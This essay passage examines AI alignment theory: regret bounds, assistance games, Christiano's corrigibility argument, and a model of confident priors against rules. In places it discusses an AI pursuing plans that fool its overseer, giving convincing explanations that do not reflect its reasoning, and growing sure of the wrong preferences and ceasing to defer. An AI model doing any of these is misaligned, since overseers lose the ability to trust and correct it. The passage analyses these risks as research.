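The 97% figure depends on the errors being random. About a third of all sequences of 21 tosses end 11 to 10, and in those a single wrong report can reverse the result. If machine A made all its errors in those sequences, one per sequence, it would be right only 79% of the time, even though it misreported 1% of tosses. With an error rate of 1.6%, it would be right 66% of the time, and machine B would be the better bet. An AI with a slightly inaccurate prior may make scattered errors, as Shah's example assumes. A hostile hypothesis produces errors in the decisions that matter most, so they would do far more damage than the same number of scattered errors.

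The two also disagreed about whether theory would have warned engineers that bridges can collapse through resonance. Shah imagined engineers proving that a bridge will stand as long as the forces on it stay below some limit. They choose the limit with wind and traffic in mind but overlook resonance, in which small, well-timed pushes add up, so the bridge falls down even though the proof is valid. He concluded that, for something as complex as the real world, people can either prove nothing or prove things from unrealistic assumptions.

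Kosoy replied that nobody has to think of resonance, because it follows from the equations for even a simple oscillator. If a force pushes such an oscillator regularly, the size of its swing, relative to how far a steady force of the same strength would move it, is

1 / √((1 − r²)² + (2ζr)²)

r is the frequency of the pushes divided by the oscillator's natural frequency, and ζ measures the damping. With ζ = 0.01, pushes at half the natural frequency move the oscillator 1.3 times as far as a steady force would, and pushes at the natural frequency move it 50 times as far. A proof that covered every force of a given strength and frequency would therefore cover resonance, even if the engineers did not know about it.

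So Kosoy is right about engineers who model the bridge's motion, but Shah is right about those who treat every load as steady, because their model has no hypothesis under which small forces can destroy a bridge. Even a model that includes resonance can leave something out. The Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State collapsed in 1940 in a fairly steady wind. Engineers usually attribute the collapse to flutter, in which a bridge's own twisting changes how the wind pushes on it. A theorem that treated the wind's force as independent of the bridge's motion would have missed this. A theorem about an AI and its user could fail in a similar way if it ignored how the AI changes the user.

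Shah doubted theoretical guarantees of safety, though not theory in general, and thought people usually trust things because they have tested them. He said he would be satisfied even without a regret bound if someone wrote down realistic assumptions that captured safety precisely enough for a program to check whether an AI was safe. The program could reject some safe systems, but not too many. Kosoy also wants researchers to write down realistic assumptions, so the two disagree mostly about whether anyone can do it.

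Kosoy accepts that experiments are necessary, but thinks people need theory to know what they can infer from them. Engineers can test a spacecraft's parts on Earth, but they need physics to predict how the parts will behave on the way to Mars. Shah asked her why she could make a sandwich without a theory, even though the ingredients were never arranged exactly as before. In the essay that grew out of her answer, *The Reasonable Effectiveness of Mathematics*, she argues that the human brain has a built-in prior suited to the environment people evolved in. This prior is good enough for making sandwiches, but it also led people to explain natural events in human terms for thousands of years. Mathematics gives people a less biased way to judge which explanations are simple.

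A researcher who extrapolates from experiments without a theory is therefore still using an unwritten prior. This seems to be Kosoy's best argument, though it doesn't show that anyone can write a better prior for something as complicated as an AI and its user. In a later note on the essay, she said she still agreed with it but that none of the main participants in the debate seemed to have changed their minds much.

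### Where the prior could come from

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who co-wrote the original papers on assistance games, thinks an AI should start out uncertain about what people want. In his book *Human Compatible* (2019), he proposes machines whose only goal is to satisfy human preferences and which learn about those preferences mainly from human behavior. On this view, designers only need a prior broad enough to include what people want, and the AI can learn the rest. Shah has described intent alignment as something like a generalization of assistance games. He hopes that an AI that is trying to help will ask questions and keep track of its uncertainty even if the human H has no fixed reward function.

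A broad prior protects people from an AI that has ruled out the truth from the start. It doesn't help the AI choose between explanations that fit H's behavior equally well, or keep it deferring to H once it has become sure of the wrong one. Stuart Armstrong, who proved with Mindermann that behavior alone can't reveal preferences, thinks designers can supply the missing assumptions only by solving the original problem of working out what human preferences are, including preferences about preferences. They would also have to reproduce people's understanding of each other's minds in a machine and, in his view, couldn't leave the key assumptions to machine learning.

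Armstrong may well be right about an AI that has to work out everything a person values, but the prior is easier to write if the AI has to infer less.

Christiano would have the AI infer as little as possible. In *Corrigibility* (2017), he describes an AI that acts on its overseer's short-term preferences, including the preference for an AI that people can correct. It switches off when someone presses the off button because that is what the overseer wants, without first weighing the evidence about the overseer's deeper values. He argues that an AI doesn't need a very accurate model of people to predict that they want a robot to stop when they press the off button, or that they don't want it to lie to them.

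One version of this AI predicts how happy the overseer would be with each action it is considering. It largely avoids Armstrong's problem, because it can check its predictions against the overseer's answers. The sensible orange lover and the perverse apple lover would both let it buy oranges, so it doesn't have to determine which of them is its overseer. But it can also repeat the overseer's mistakes, because if a plan would fool the overseer, the AI may correctly predict that the overseer would approve of it.

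Christiano answered that if an AI considers an action because the action is manipulative, it should be able to predict that the overseer would object to a description of it. Yudkowsky suggested that such predictions only seem easy to humans. Christiano replied that it is objectively easier to judge whether someone is being misled than to devise the deception. He added that smarter systems should be better at this judgment, so developers would learn long in advance whether their AIs could make it. His argument seems plausible for ordinary lies, but less so for the persuasive but mistaken moral arguments that worried Wei Dai, since the AI itself might believe them.

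Christiano contrasts this with an AI that lets people correct it only because correction serves the long-term values it has inferred. If those values differ even slightly from the overseer's, the AI and the overseer become adversaries. He thinks the same can happen in an assistance game, because the AI's model of people will inevitably be wrong somewhere.

He also expects a corrigible AI to improve. Even if it knows its overseer's preferences only roughly, it knows that the overseer would like it to understand them better. Suppose each AI designs its successor and introduces one new error. If every AI passes on all the errors it inherits, they accumulate without limit. If each AI instead removes half of its inherited errors before adding a new one, the number settles near two, even if the first AI had 20. Christiano calls this a broad basin of attraction because many starting points lead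 to a good result. The figures are only illustrative, and nobody knows whether real systems would remove errors faster than they add them.

A commenter on *Corrigibility* tried to express this idea as a Bayesian prior. The AI would start out certain that its goal is to do what humans want, but uncertain about what that is. It would also judge its plans pessimistically, because a search through many plans tends to find ones the AI has overrated. If 1,000 plans are all worth nothing and the AI's estimates have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1, the best-looking plan will seem worth about 3.2 points. Making the AI certain of its goal is risky because no evidence can change a prior probability of 1 (Cromwell's rule), so the AI would keep that goal even if its version of "what humans want" were subtly wrong.

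Wei Dai doubted that an AI with a mind very unlike ours could learn to model people well before it became powerful. Until then, he thought, the AI would have to refuse many requests or make more mistakes than a human assistant. Christiano replied that modeling the user is only one of many things that affect how dangerous an assistant is, and that a human-level AI might be no worse at modeling users than people are. He admitted that his argument mostly covers situations like those in training. If the AI's predictions fail in new situations, its learned corrigibility fails too. He suggested adversarial training, in which people search for inputs that cause failures, but this can't show that no such inputs remain.

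Some researchers would make the most important safeguards independent of what the AI learns, as Nayebi does with his fixed reward for deferring. Spizzirri, by contrast, thinks any fixed description of values will eventually stop fitting the world, partly because AI changes the world. For example, developers might train an AI to be "transparent" when that means explaining its reasoning clearly. If the AI later learns to give clear, convincing explanations that don't reflect how it reached its answers, "transparent" could mean either explaining clearly or explaining accurately, and the training never distinguished the two.

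A Bayesian learner can have this problem even though it keeps updating. If none of its hypotheses distinguishes clear explanations from faithful ones, it cannot learn the difference from any evidence. Spizzirri accepts fixed descriptions for limited tools that people monitor. For autonomous systems, he wants values that keep developing through contact with people, though he leaves open whether anyone can build such a system.

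| Proposal | Who supplies the prior? | How could people tell that it is wrong? | What happens if they don't notice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kosoy's regret bounds | Theorists | The AI predicts the user's answers badly, or another science contradicts an assumption | The theorem no longer protects anyone |
| Russell's uncertain machines | Designers, who make it as broad as they can | The AI keeps failing to predict people's choices | The AI may become sure of the wrong preferences and stop deferring |
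| Christiano's corrigible AI | The training data and the network's inductive bias | The overseer objects to actions the AI expected them to approve | The AI acts against the overseer's wishes, but may still accept correction |
| Nayebi's fixed terms | Designers, though deferring doesn't depend on a prior over what people want | Tests show that a term rewards the wrong behavior | The AI keeps following the faulty term |
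| *Spizzirri*'s developing values | People and surroundings, through continuing contact | People object to how the AI's values are changing | Bad surroundings can teach it bad values |

### When a confident prior is wrong

The last column matters most if designers choose a very confident prior. Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Alignment by Socialization*, compare what such a prior gains when it is right with what it costs when it is wrong. In their model, an AI repeatedly meets a situation in which it can either complete a task or follow a rule. For example, sharing a document might complete the task but break a rule against sharing it. Each time, people reward one of the two actions, and the AI sees which. After n encounters, k of which rewarded the task, it chooses the task with probability

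(α + k) / (α + β + n)

The numbers α and β describe the prior. The AI starts as if it had already had α encounters that rewarded the task and β that rewarded the rule. A designer who is confident that people never want the document shared can choose a large β. If β is infinite, the prohibition is absolute, and no experience can change the AI's behavior.

Brennan and colleagues also consider a prior that gives 99% probability to the hypothesis that people never reward the task and spreads the other 1% evenly over all possible rates. The following results are for α = 1. The second column is for the case where people never reward the task, and the third is for the case where they reward it 5% of the time. The last column is for an AI that has learned the rule from 100 encounters with people and then enters training that rewards only the task.

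| Prior | Average violations in 139 encounters if the designer is right | Chance that a group of 100 copies survives 139 encounters if the designer is wrong | Encounters in task-only training before the AI chooses the task at least half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 4.5 | 92% | 100 |
| β = 10,000 | 0.014 | 0.1% | 10,099 |
| 99% on "never", the rest spread evenly | 0.010 | 4% | 100 |
| Prohibition | 0 | 0.1% | Never |

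A copy survives an encounter only if it takes the rewarded action, and the operator then restores the group to 100 copies. If no copy takes the rewarded action, the group is lost. This is much harsher than most real deployments, where an operator could retrain an overcautious AI instead of losing it. The survival figures therefore exaggerate the consequences of being wrong.

The speed of recovery doesn't depend on that harsh rule. Suppose people reward the task 5% of the time. With β = 10,000, the AI needs about 10,000 encounters before it chooses the task half as often as it should. With the 99% prior, a single reward for the task rules out "never". If that happens on the 20th encounter, the AI's estimate of the rate jumps to 2/22, or about 9%. Both priors encode high confidence, but the second can change quickly when the evidence contradicts it, so a designer who is nearly sure of a rule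 would usually do better with that kind.

The disadvantage, shown in the last column, is that the 99% prior gives no extra protection against task-only training, because the first reward for the task removes the AI's confidence in the rule. With β = 10,000, the AI resists bad training about 100 times as long, for the same reason that it is slow to accept a correction. Brennan and colleagues recommend choosing between learning and prohibition based on how much harm a violation would do and how sure the designers are of the rule. A prohibition on helping build a biological weapon seems reasonable on both counts, but a prohibition on ever sharing a particular document could easily be a mistake.

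Unlike a real AI, their learner sees which action people rewarded even when it took the other one. The agent that sat still never got this evidence, so even a less confident prior might not have helped. They also ran experiments with small neural networks, but they say these don't establish that deployed language models learn the same way.

The learner also treats every reward alike, whether it comes from people correcting a mistaken rule or from an automated scorer that checks only whether the task was finished. An AI that could identify the source of each reward could learn from the people and ignore the scorer. But designers would have to decide in advance whose rewards count as evidence about what people want, and they could get that wrong too.
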